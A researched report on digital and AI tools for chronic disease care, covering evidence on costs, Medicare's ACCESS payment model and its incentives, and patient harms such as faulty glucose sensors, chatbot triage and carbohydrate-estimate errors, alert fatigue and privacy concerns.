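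There is almost no evidence about disabled people. The trial excluded people whose medical condition prevented moderate exercise, and people with dementia or a major psychiatric disorder such as schizophrenia. These exclusions make sense for safety, but some schizophrenia drugs cause weight gain and raise glucose, so the trial left out people at particularly high risk. Ekwunife and colleagues looked for differences by age, income, location and starting risk, but not disability. Many of the tools are also designed for able-bodied users. A wheelchair user can't stand on the connected scale, a phone doesn't count wheelchair pushes as steps, and a blind user may be unable to check whether the software has recognised the food in a photograph.

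## Does it save money, and who pays for it?

No one has shown that automated care for chronic disease lowers total medical spending. People who claim savings may mean that software costs less than human coaches, that healthier patients need less treatment, or that patients can stop taking expensive drugs. Software almost certainly costs less than a coach for each extra patient. The evidence for the other two claims is weaker, and much of it comes from companies that sell the programmes. In the US, employers and insurers have been the main buyers. Since July 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has also paid for such programmes through a scheme called ACCESS.

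### Software instead of coaches

An app can send prompts to another thousand people at almost no extra cost, whereas a coach who takes on more patients has less time for each. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* cites this low extra cost as a reason for paying a flat yearly fee. Some costs still rise with the number of patients, such as Sweetch's scales or the time nurses spend following up heart failure alerts.

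The Johns Hopkins team planned a cost analysis of the app and the coaches, but the trial's main results cover weight, activity and HbA1c, not cost. Success rates in the two groups were almost identical, so the cheaper programme would be better value. Even if the app costs less to run, the buyer saves money only if the seller charges less.

Cheap software can also raise total spending if the buyer pays for each use. CMS gives this as a reason not to pay for technology-supported care by the activity, since the number of clinicians no longer limits how much of it a company can supply. Medicare's spending on remote monitoring illustrates the risk. When a patient's device sends readings from home, doctors can bill Medicare roughly $90 a month for the device and 20 minutes of staff time, whether or not the patient benefits. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2024 that these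 payments had grown from about $15 million in 2019 to more than $300 million in 2022, and that about 43% of the patients had not received all three parts of the service (set-up, the device and treatment management). By 2024 the payments had passed $500 million. The inspector general examined billing, so these figures don't show how many patients benefited.

### Lower medical bills

Vendors often report that their programmes reduce medical spending. Livongo, a diabetes monitoring company, funded a 2019 study in which members' medical bills were about $88 a month lower than those of similar people who had not joined. But the members had chosen to join, so they may have differed from the others in ways that also lowered their bills. The randomised trials of workplace wellness programmes, which avoided this problem, found no significant effect on medical spending. A study of Lark members estimated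 savings with a model rather than from medical bills.

Medicare had a better result when it tested the coach-led Diabetes Prevention Program at YMCAs. Its actuaries estimated savings of $2,650 per person over 15 months, but this estimate also came from comparing people who joined with people who did not.

A programme can be worth buying even if it doesn't save money. In a ten-year analysis of the original prevention trial, the lifestyle programme cost roughly $10,000 for each extra year of healthy life, which is cheap by the standards of American medicine. Whether prevention pays for itself depends heavily on its price. In the earlier example, 24 people must use an app for three years to prevent one case of diabetes. At the rates CMS now pays for early-stage patients ($360 in the first year and $180 in each later year), that would cost $17,280. If a newly diagnosed patient costs an extra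 $3,000 a year, the programme would need almost six years to pay for itself. An equally effective app priced at $50 a year would need just over one year.

The savings may also go to someone other than the buyer. An employer that pays for a 45-year-old's app may lose her to another company long before she would have needed treatment for diabetes. Medicare keeps most of its patients for life, so it has a stronger financial reason to invest in prevention.

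### The Peterson assessments

The best-known independent assessments come from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), an American nonprofit. In March 2024 it reviewed eight digital diabetes programmes, including those of Omada, Teladoc and Virta. It found that they generally lowered HbA1c by about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points more than usual care, but raised total spending because they cost more than they saved on treatment. It made a partial exception for Virta, whose strict low-carbohydrate diet had brought some highly motivated patients into remission.

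Several of the companies disputed the findings and argued that the institute had given too little weight to results from their ordinary customers. This is a weak objection if the customer studies had no control group. A fairer complaint is that an average over several products is a poor measure of the best one. In the Twin Health trial, published the following year, the fall was one point greater than with usual care, well outside PHTI's range.

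Later assessments were more favourable to some products. PHTI found that app-based exercise therapy for back and joint pain worked about as well as seeing a physiotherapist and could cost less. It judged blood pressure products worth their price if they helped clinicians adjust medication, but not if they offered only monitoring or coaching. CMS cites the assessments as evidence that many digital health products are cost-effective. That is a reasonable summary of the findings on joint pain but not of those on diabetes, one of the conditions for which CMS now pays the most.

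### Fewer drugs

The strongest evidence on drugs comes from the Twin Health trial, in which the share of patients taking GLP-1 drugs fell from 41% to 6%. If the drugs cost an insurer $10,000 a year, stopping them in 35 of every 100 patients would save $3,500 a year per patient in the programme. If they cost $3,000, the saving would be $1,050. GLP-1 prices have been falling, so the programme's savings will shrink.

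The insurer would have to subtract from these savings the price of the programme and the cost of any heart attacks or kidney failure that the drugs would have prevented. Twin Health collaborated on the trial, and the larger study of its customers had no control group.

### How ACCESS pays

ACCESS began on 5 July 2026 and will run for ten years. It is open to people in Original Medicare, which Medicare runs directly rather than through private insurers. Patients can sign up with a participating organisation themselves or through their doctor. CMS groups the conditions into tracks and pays the organisation a fixed amount for each patient, at rates listed in *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*.

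| Track | Conditions | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic | High blood pressure, or at least two of prediabetes, abnormal cholesterol and excess weight | $360 | $180 |
| Heart, kidney and metabolic | Diabetes, moderate chronic kidney disease, or disease of the arteries | $420 | $210 |
| Muscles and joints | Chronic pain | $180 | none |
| Behavioural health | Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

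The $90 rate applies only to depression and anxiety after the first year. CMS pays 80% of each amount, and the patient owes the rest unless the organisation waives it for everyone. For a new diabetes patient, CMS's share is at most $336. CMS pays half in monthly instalments and withholds the other half until the year ends.

To earn the full amount, an organisation must get at least half of its patients to their targets. A patient with diabetes, for example, must bring HbA1c below 7.5% or lower it by one point, and have a systolic pressure below 130 mmHg or lower it by 15 mmHg. The patient must also either have a body mass index below 30 without much weight gain or lose 5% of body weight, and meet a cholesterol target. Patients who miss any target or drop out count as failures.

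A patient with an 80% chance of meeting each of four targets has only a 41% chance of meeting all four, if the chances are independent. In practice, a patient who does well on one measure will often do well on the others, which makes meeting all four more likely. Dropout makes the targets harder to reach. If an organisation lost 43% of its patients, the average in studies of digital self-management, 88% of the rest would have to meet every target for half of the original group to do so.

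If fewer than half of patients succeed, CMS reduces the payment in proportion, so an organisation with a 40% success rate gets 80% of the full amount. CMS will not cut more than half of the payment, but it can remove organisations that perform badly. It can also reduce payments by up to a quarter if too many patients start treatment for the same condition elsewhere. If both cuts apply, CMS makes only the larger one.

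### What $420 buys

Suppose a health coach costs $100,000 a year, including salary, benefits and office costs. The coach must cover about 240 patients at $420 per patient, or about 1,100 at $90. A coach who works 1,800 hours a year would then have about seven and a half hours a year for each patient at the higher rate and a little over an hour and a half at the lower one.

The real figures are worse, because the payment must also cover software, blood pressure cuffs, medical supervision and the cost of finding patients. CMS's *ACCESS Model Outcome-Aligned Payment (OAP) Billing Guidelines* also mention a 2% cut required by federal budget law. An organisation that waives the patients' share would receive about $329 for a new diabetes patient, and its coach would need about 300 such patients. At the minimum payment, the coach would need about 600.

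The programmes with the largest effects on diabetes used far more staff time than this. Sugar.Fit's schedule of three calls a week comes to about 39 calls in 90 days. At ten minutes each, they would take six and a half of the seven and a half hours, not counting video sessions. Participants therefore plan to use AI for most contact with patients and keep staff for problems the software can't handle. Trials provide little evidence that this will be enough to reach the targets. In the Johns Hopkins trial, 17% of the people using the automated app lost 5% of their weight. An organisation with no better results would earn only the minimum if all its patients had a body mass index well above 30.

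### Two views of the rates

Omada Health, one of the largest companies in the field, chose not to apply to the ACCESS Model. Its president told Fierce Healthcare that he supported paying for outcomes but that the rates did not cover the cost of good care. Hinge Health, which treats joint pain, also stayed out, according to Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model*, and the research firm Capstone warned that participants could lose money. Rebernik (2026) reports in *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services to Launch Landmark ACCESS Program* that Robert Longyear, a health policy consultant and co-founder of a remote monitoring company, expects many organisations to leave, particularly those that supply expensive devices.

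Defenders of the rates say that low payments are the purpose of the scheme. Aneesh Chopra, a former US chief technology officer, called the rates "just right". Brandon Ballinger, co-founder of the heart health start-up Empirical Health, argued that this care cannot be provided by hiring more people because America has too few primary care staff, so Medicare was right to set a price that requires software. Withings, which makes connected scales and watches, said the rates suited its costs, but it makes its own devices and spends little on marketing.

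Both sides may be right about their own businesses. Omada would lose money at $420 because of its staffing costs, while a company with almost no coaches could make a profit if its patients improved. Ashul Govil, medical director at Story Health, questioned whether the companies that can afford to work at these rates know how to treat patients, noting that most of the accepted organisations had never delivered care or shown results.

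By April 2026, CMS had accepted more than 150 organisations, most of which had not previously served Medicare patients, according to CMS (2026). They include the coaching app Lark, the wearable maker Whoop and Doctronic, an AI doctor start-up. Some may use devices that the Food and Drug Administration has not yet authorised, under a pilot called TEMPO.

Established clinics have a different reason to hesitate, because an organisation in ACCESS can't bill Medicare for any other service to the same patients. They can instead refer patients to a participating organisation and earn about $30 each time they review an update, up to about $100 a year. American Action Forum's *Medicare’s ACCESS Model Goes Live* questions whether this covers the extra work, and predicts that many older patients will need help in person, which the rates would hardly pay for. In the Johns Hopkins trial, though, older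 people used the app more.

### Choosing easy patients

Paying for results gives organisations a reason to prefer patients who are likely to do well. CMS tried to limit this by measuring improvement from each patient's starting point. For example, a man with a systolic pressure of 170 meets the target by reaching 155, although his doctor would want it below 130. CMS also pays the lower, later-year rate for new patients who already meet every target, and it plans to publish results adjusted for how ill each organisation's patients were.

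The incentive remains because the payment is the same for easy and difficult patients, as McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS* points out. Suppose this man also has an HbA1c of 10% and a body mass index of 38, while a woman meets every target except blood pressure, which is 132. He must lose 5% of his weight and improve on two other measures, and she must lower her blood pressure by 3 mmHg, but the organisation gets $420 for either patient. It can't legally turn him away without a CMS-approved reason, but it can propose extra exclusions when it applies and decide where to advertise. If a doctor refers a patient with diabetes or high blood pressure who already meets every target, the organisation gets the full first-year rate just for keeping the patient there.

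The formula also affects which patients get attention after joining. For an organisation with 100 new diabetes patients, each success between the 25th and the 50th adds $672 to what CMS pays, and successes outside that range add nothing. The organisation earns most by concentrating on patients close to their targets. Once 50 patients have succeeded, it has no direct financial reason to help another patient with an HbA1c of 10%.

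Organisations can also be paid for chance variation in readings. A woman whose systolic pressure averages 140 might measure 150 when she enrols and 135 a year later, which would meet the 15-point target even though her average hasn't changed. The final measurement can be taken any time from 90 days before the end of the year to 60 days after it, and later worsening doesn't cancel an early success. A patient with a connected cuff may supply many readings in those five months, so CMS will have to check which ones organisations submit.

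An organisation can also reach the targets with medication. GLP-1 drugs lower both weight and HbA1c, and the pharmacy bills Medicare for them separately, so the organisation gets the credit without paying for the drug. This may often be good treatment, but it is the opposite of what Twin Health claims to offer, and it could cost Medicare far more than $420 a patient. CMS says it will look for signs of excessive treatment.

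### Will ACCESS save Medicare money?

The actuarial firm Milliman warns in *CMMI's ACCESS model* (2026) that the payments add to costs unless patients use less of other care. For a new diabetes patient, Medicare could pay up to $336 to the organisation and $100 to the patient's doctor, so other spending would have to fall by $436 to break even. This would be easy if ACCESS replaced remote monitoring at about $1,000 a year, but much harder for patients who would otherwise have had no such service. The Congressional Budget Office found in 2023 that CMS's Innovation Center, which designed ACCESS, had raised federal spending by more than $5 billion in its first decade.

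ACCESS has a better built-in test than most payment schemes. In the first year, CMS randomly assigns about 10% of the people who try to enrol to a control group, which gets ordinary Medicare care for 12 months. Longyear points out that volunteers may be healthier or more comfortable with apps than other patients. This could inflate an organisation's success rate, but it shouldn't bias the comparison with the control group, whose members also volunteered. The main limitation is that the evaluation will cover many different products, so it may show whether ACCESS as a whole saves money without showing which products were responsible or how much AI contributed.

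In September 2026, before any patient had completed a year in the ACCESS model, CMS announced that it would add heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and tobacco cessation in spring 2027, and lengthen the payment period for chronic pain, according to Vaidya (2026) in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*. Heart failure may be the hardest condition to manage at the model's low payment rates, since the trial in which monitoring worked best had a centre staffed around the clock. Private insurers covering 165 million people have also pledged to adopt similar payments, according to Payerchin (2026) in *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume*.

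Early reports give the number of organisations rather than patients. Payerchin gives 160 in September, while American Action Forum gives more than 180 at launch. Medicare was still mailing letters to introduce the scheme in late November, according to *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), a notice from NCPA, the association of independent pharmacists. The first patients will complete their year in July 2027, and organisations then have 60 days to submit final results. CMS can make ACCESS permanent only if its actuaries certify that the scheme improves care without raising spending, or lowers spending without harming care.

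## How can these systems harm patients?

Faulty glucose sensors account for the largest number of reported injuries. The evidence on chatbots is mainly a few case reports and tests on invented patients, so nobody knows how often their advice injures people. These systems can also harm patients without making an error. For example, an accurate sleep score can make someone anxious, and a company can shut down a service that its users depend on.

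### False glucose readings

In November 2025, the American company Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low glucose readings. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one production line, which had supplied about 3 million sensors to the United States. About half of these had probably already been used or expired. Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the US, and seven deaths, all outside the US. By 7 January 2026, the number of reported serious injuries had risen to 860, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. In February, the agency put the recall in its most serious class.

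A falsely low glucose reading can be dangerous even though it doesn't lead anyone to inject too much insulin. A patient who sees 65 mg/dL when the true value is 200 may eat sugar and skip the next dose. In type 1 diabetes, going without insulin can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, in which the body burns fat so fast that the blood turns acidic. It can kill within days. An automated pump connected to such a sensor would cut background insulin every few minutes without the patient doing anything.

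The reports don't prove that the sensors caused every injury, since people with diabetes also have emergencies while wearing accurate sensors. Abbott calls the events "potentially associated" with the fault. Some cases also go unreported, because a patient who falls ill may never suspect the sensor. If Americans wore 1.5 million of the sensors, 57 reports amount to about one for every 26,000 sensors.

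The usual safeguard is a finger-prick test when a glucose sensor's reading doesn't match how the patient feels. This protects only patients who doubt the reading, and manufacturers sell the sensors as a replacement for finger-prick tests.

### Three extra units of insulin

Overestimating the carbohydrate in a meal does harm faster than a falsely low reading, because the patient takes insulin for carbohydrate they didn't eat. Illinois Extension's *Insulin Sensitivity Factor and Insulin-to-Carbohydrate Ratios* gives the example of a lunch with 60 g of carbohydrate, which takes 6 units of insulin at one unit per 10 g. If an app estimated the same lunch at 90 g, the patient would take 9 units, three more than needed. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the extra insulin would lower it by about 150 mg/dL. For a patient who would have ended the afternoon at 130 mg/dL on the correct dose, the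 calculated level is below zero.

In practice the liver releases some glucose, and most people feel shaky and eat something. About 30 g of sugar would offset the three extra units of insulin. The danger is greatest for someone who is asleep or no longer feels the warning signs. Mealtime insulin works for three to six hours, so an overdose at dinner can still lower glucose at midnight.

The fall in glucose caused by overestimating carbohydrate varies between patients. Diabetes Education Services' *Insulin Therapy 2023* (2023) gives typical values of 10 to 15 g of carbohydrate per unit of insulin and a fall of 30 to 50 mg/dL per unit, so a 30 g overestimate could lower glucose by 60 to 150 mg/dL. The fall depends little on how much insulin the patient normally takes. UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, teaches patients to estimate the grams covered by one unit by dividing 500 by their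 total daily dose. A common companion rule divides 1,800 by the same total to estimate the fall per unit. A 30 g overestimate would then lower glucose by (30 × total ÷ 500) × (1,800 ÷ total), or 108 mg/dL, whatever the total. By these rules, the mistake is about as dangerous for a child on 15 units a day as for an adult on 60.

An automated pump can only partly undo the mistake. For someone who takes 50 units a day, background insulin is about one unit an hour, so a pump that stopped it completely would take three hours to withhold three units. The mealtime dose has its strongest effect well before then.

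Errors this large occurred in the Diabettech test, where GPT-5.4's average estimate for a cheese sandwich with 40 g of carbohydrate was 74 g. On the five foods with firm reference values, 37% of GPT-5.4's answers would have caused an insulin dosing error of more than two units, and 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's would have caused an error of more than five units. None of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers would have caused an error of more than two units.

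Patients also make errors when they count carbohydrates themselves. *Carbohydrate counting knowledge and its association with diabetes distress* cites average errors of 15% to 28% per meal, or 9 to 17 g on a 60 g lunch. Diabettech's author argues that people's estimates at least vary less than a model's, but his test didn't include any people. A fair comparison would have people and models estimate the same meals.

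Sending a model the same meal photograph several times seems to help little. Li (2026), in *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error*, tested eight recent models on 802 weighed meals and found that repeated requests changed the calorie error by at most 1.4 percentage points. Every model also underestimated protein, most of all in high-protein meals. That could mislead people with kidney disease whose doctors have told them to limit protein.

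The risk is greater when software passes a carbohydrate estimate straight to a dose calculation. Diabettech took its prompt from iAPS, an open-source system for automated insulin delivery. Its article *Bolt AI into your loop* describes users adding language models to such systems to count carbohydrate and tune settings. DTN-UK, the British network, has ruled out general-purpose LLMs as insulin calculators but accepts them for a first estimate of carbohydrate.

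### Advice that poisoned a patient

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who developed bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT and replacing table salt with sodium bromide he bought online. He had read about the dangers of salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After three months of using bromide, he went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors detained him for psychiatric care. The bromide in his blood was more than 230 times the upper limit of normal. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

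The man's doctors never saw his conversation with the chatbot, so they don't know what it told him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer and noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. The answer might have been useful to a chemist cleaning equipment. When asked for comment, OpenAI referred the reporter to its terms of service, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*.

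This is one case, involving a model several generations old and a man who was experimenting on himself. But many patients with high blood pressure are trying to cut down on salt, and a newer model could harm some of them even with much better advice, such as recommending a salt substitute made from potassium chloride. These substitutes lower blood pressure and suit most people, but in someone who has kidney disease or takes certain blood pressure drugs, they can raise potassium enough to stop the heart. A chatbot that doesn't have the patient's drug list and kidney results has to ask for them before it recommends a substitute.

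### Missed emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which offers health guidance to the public. OpenAI soon reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the feature on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations, and compared its advice with the urgency that three doctors had assigned. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

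Those 64 responses came from only four cases: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each written with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other five all came from the ketoacidosis case with test results, in which a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes was very thirsty and nauseated and had slightly acidic blood. Some answers cited his normal potassium as reassuring. ChatGPT Health missed none of the 128 presentations of stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies.

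In borderline cases, adding a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. People with a long-term illness may often hear such remarks because their families are used to seeing them unwell.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object that the test resembled an exam more than a conversation. The prompt required a single-letter answer and ruled out follow-up questions. They tested six other models on the same four emergency cases, without the 16 variations. With the original prompt, the models under-rated the urgency in 8 of 48 responses (17%), all to the asthma case without test results. When the models answered in free text, the figure rose to 50%, but all the answers counted as failures recommended same-day care, which the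 scoring treated as too slow. Many also told the patient to go to an emergency department if a further check gave a bad result.

The answer format mattered most in a separate asthma case, where Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in none of the 25 where it had to choose a letter. The 52% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots miss emergencies in real conversations. However, Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and it is still worrying that a chatbot's advice on an asthma attack can depend on the answer format.

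Later models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-rated the urgency of high-risk breathing problems in 8% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%, based on 50 responses from each model.

A better measure of harm is whether people make worse decisions with a chatbot than without one. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through medical scenarios using either an LLM or their usual sources. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 35%, and were no better than the control group at this or at choosing how urgently to seek care. The models tested, such as GPT-4o,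 are now old, but a better model doesn't help much if the user leaves out a key symptom.

Specialised tools may do better. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study in which patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately after using an AI symptom checker. A fixed rule, like the one that alerted Ruth's nurse, always gives the same answer for the same symptoms, but it covers only the symptoms its designers listed.

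### Drugs withdrawn too fast

Programmes that improve patients' diets often have to reduce their medication. Someone who takes insulin or a sulfonylurea and suddenly eats much less carbohydrate needs a lower dose within days, or their blood glucose may fall too low. Cutting the dose too far is also dangerous. Some people diagnosed with type 2 diabetes have a slowly developing form of type 1, and stopping their insulin can cause ketoacidosis.

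The harm from stopping drugs that protect the heart and kidneys may take years to appear, and a glucose sensor won't show it. The EMPA-REG OUTCOME trial (2015) compared an SGLT2 inhibitor with a placebo in about 7,000 people with type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease. Over about three years, 3.7% of those on the drug and 5.9% of those on placebo died of cardiovascular causes. If stopping the drug removed that benefit, there would be about one extra cardiovascular death over three years for every 45 people who stopped.

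Nearly all the Twin Health patients who took SGLT2 inhibitors stopped taking them, but the trial had excluded the people most likely to be harmed by stopping. If a programme used the same approach with sicker patients, their glucose results could be excellent while their risk of dying from heart disease rose.

### Fifty false alarms a day

Monitoring can also harm patients by producing more alerts than staff can handle. Suppose a programme monitors 1,000 patients, and each day five of them have a problem that needs attention. Software with 90% sensitivity flags 4.5 of the five on average. With 95% specificity, it also flags 5% of the other 995, or about 50. Staff receive about 54 alerts a day, of which about 50 are false. Reviewing all 54 takes nine hours at ten minutes each.

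Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false alerts to about ten a day. This usually requires a stricter threshold, which also misses more real problems. If sensitivity fell to 70%, staff would get about 13 alerts a day, and the software would miss three real problems every two days instead of one.

Clinicians who receive many unhelpful alerts start to ignore them. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug safety warnings in prescribing software and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that the odds of a clinician accepting a reminder fell by about 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit. If the nurse in the example skipped half of the alerts at random, she would miss about half of the day's five real problems.

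The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recorded 98 alarm-related incidents between 2009 and mid-2012, 80 of which ended in death. It cited estimates that 85% to 99% of hospital alarms need no clinical action, a range that includes the 92% in the example. A hospital nurse can walk to the bed to check on a patient, but a nurse who monitors people at home has to rely on them answering the phone.

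### Anxiety about sleep

Some people worry so much about their sleep data that they sleep worse. Baron and colleagues, who named this problem "orthosomnia" in 2017, described three patients who had sought treatment because of what their trackers showed. One of them still believed her tracker's reports of poor sleep after a night in a sleep laboratory showed that she slept deeply. Patients may also spend longer in bed to improve their score, although treatment for insomnia involves spending less time there.

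An experiment by Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) suggests that a sleep score can itself do harm. They gave 63 people with insomnia a wrist device, then gave them made-up reports of how they had slept. Those told they had slept badly felt sleepier and less alert during the day than those told they had slept well. The errors that watches and rings make in people who lie awake can therefore affect how those people feel the next day.

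Lee and colleagues describe this anxiety as a drawback of sleep tracking, but they haven't yet tested whether people who use SAGE worry less. Three case histories and one small experiment are too little evidence to estimate how common orthosomnia is. Most people who see a poor sleep score probably aren't bothered by it.

### Calorie tracking and eating disorders

A calorie tracker can reinforce an eating disorder. If an app records only 700 calories in a day, the user may have forgotten to log dinner. But if the user has anorexia, the record might be accurate, and a congratulatory message would then reward them for starving.

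Levinson and colleagues (2017) surveyed 105 people with eating disorders. About three-quarters had used the calorie-counting app MyFitnessPal, and 73% of those users thought it had contributed to their disorder. This doesn't show that the app caused any of the illnesses, because people who already restrict their food are more likely to want a calorie counter. Hahn and colleagues (2021) tested cause more directly by randomly assigning 200 female students at low risk of an eating disorder either to track calories for about a month or not to. They found no increase in eating disorder symptoms among the students who tracked. However, the trial left out people who are already vulnerable, who probably face most of the danger.

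The Johns Hopkins trial of Sweetch (Abusamaan et al.) also excluded people with anorexia, bulimia or binge eating disorder, among other diagnoses. This protected them, but it means the trial provides no evidence that the app is safe for them. Binge eating is more common among people with obesity or type 2 diabetes than in the general population, and many people who binge eat have no diagnosis, so a health system that checks only medical records will enrol some of them.

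Advice that suits one group of patients can be dangerous for another. A weight-loss programme for people with prediabetes might suggest cutting 500 to 1,000 calories a day, but in 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association took its chatbot, Tessa, offline after users reported that it had given the same advice.

### Over-reliance by patients and clinicians

Patients can't judge an answer by how confident it sounds. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 responses that under-rated a psychiatric emergency. All 23 had a high confidence rating, as did 96% of responses overall. In Diabettech's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimates were off by an average of 17 g when its stated confidence was above 0.85 and by 9 g when it was lower.

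A missing alert can also falsely reassure patients. Someone whose watch hasn't warned of sleep apnoea, or whose glucose alarm hasn't sounded, may put off seeing a doctor. This harm is hard to count because people rarely report alerts they didn't receive.

Designers often rely on a clinician to catch the software's mistakes, but clinicians tend to go along with those mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. A nurse approving dozens of drafted messages an hour has less time for each than a radiologist has for an X-ray, and so may miss more mistakes.

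Clinicians may also lose skills they no longer practise. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of them before the centres introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes could explain part of the fall. No comparable study covers diabetes care, where the equivalent skill might be adjusting insulin from a patient's own notes when the software is down.

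### Services that change or close

Software updates can make a working device faulty. In 2024, a version of Tandem Diabetes Care's phone app for its insulin pump kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths. Updates to a chatbot or a meal-photo model are harder to notice because they change the answers but not the app's appearance.

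A monitoring service can also fail while the device works. Over a weekend in late 2019, Dexcom's servers stopped sending data from its glucose sensors to relatives' phones. Parents who relied on alerts on their phones to wake them had no warning that these had stopped. The child's receiver still sounded its own alarm, but a child can sleep through it.

Patients can also lose a system when its maker closes or leaves the market. When Johnson & Johnson closed its insulin pump business, Animas, in 2017, about 90,000 people had to move to another pump. Pear Therapeutics, which sold prescription apps for insomnia and addiction, went bankrupt in 2023. Losing a walking coach is a nuisance, but losing a programme that controls glucose is more serious if the patient's doctor stopped a drug because of it. Unless someone notices that the programme has ended, the patient's glucose can rise for months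 before the next blood test.

### Why small trials miss rare harms

The Johns Hopkins trial's protocol scheduled two evaluations of adverse events over the year and a short well-being questionnaire at each of the three main visits. These checks should detect a hospital stay but could easily miss a month of anxious dieting. Because the trial excluded many people with serious illnesses, its participants were also less likely to be harmed than many of the patients a health system would enrol.

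A trial can miss a rare harm even if it records every case, because the harm may not happen to anyone in it. If a study of *n* people finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For the 183 people assigned to Sweetch, that would be about 1.6%.

Small studies can also miss rare harms from chatbots. Google tested one that took medical histories from 98 patients while doctors watched. The doctors never had to stop a conversation on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The true rate of safety stops could still be as high as about 3%. If one conversation in a thousand required a stop, a study of 98 would have a 91% chance of including none.

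Researchers need about 3,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one person in a thousand. Showing that the software caused the harm takes far more people. If the harm affects one person in a thousand without the software and the software doubles that rate, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a trial of that size could have missed the fault in Abbott's sensors if the sensors used in the trial had come from a different production line.

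## Does constant monitoring weaken patients' autonomy and privacy?

Monitoring gives patients information and choices they once had to get from a clinic. It also gives companies detailed records of patients' lives and a way to influence patients' behaviour. Walking prompts seem too weak to override anyone's judgement. Patients have better reason to worry that someone else has chosen the goals, that the terms can change after they agree, and that health privacy law may not cover their data.

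### What patients gain and lose

The best evidence that monitoring can give patients more control comes from high blood pressure. In TASMINH2, a British trial published in 2010, McManus and colleagues randomly assigned 527 people with poorly controlled blood pressure to usual care or self-management. The self-managing patients measured their blood pressure at home and raised their own drug doses, a decision doctors normally make, under a plan they had agreed with their doctor. After a year, their systolic pressure had fallen by 17.6 mmHg, compared with 12.2 mmHg in usual care.

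Patients who need the clinic less do not always have more control. In the small trial of a voice assistant for insulin, patients no longer had to wait for an appointment to change their dose, but the assistant told them what to take. Round-the-clock help does not always lead to better decisions either. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that about seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, yet in Bean and colleagues' experiment, people using LLMs were no better at choosing how urgently to seek care than people without them.

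In *Are Health Nudges (Dis)Empowering?*, Tengland (2026) counts a change as empowering if it increases a person's control over what determines their well-being, for example by adding knowledge, skills or self-confidence. A glucose sensor that shows a patient how rice affects her blood sugar is empowering by this standard, because she keeps the knowledge when she takes the sensor off. Green or red labels on her meals may improve her diet just as much but teach her less, so she may lose the benefit when her subscription ends.

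Measuring an activity can also make it feel like work. In six experiments, Etkin (2016) found that people who tracked activities such as walking or reading did more of them but enjoyed them less, and were less inclined to continue afterwards. Her participants were not managing an illness, so the findings may not apply to patients, who may care more about avoiding a stroke than about enjoying a walk.

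### Prompts that learn

A nudge presents a choice in a way that makes one option more likely without removing the others, such as putting fruit in front of the chocolate cake in a cafeteria. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, argued that software had made nudges far more powerful. A speed hump is the same for every driver, whereas a navigation app tracks where each driver goes and updates its suggestions. She called this continuous, personalised form a hypernudge.

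Ruth's app fits that description. After she ignored its suggestions to walk in the morning, it began suggesting noon instead. The company can store her responses and reuse them for other purposes, and it can use thousands of other people's responses to decide what to try on her next.

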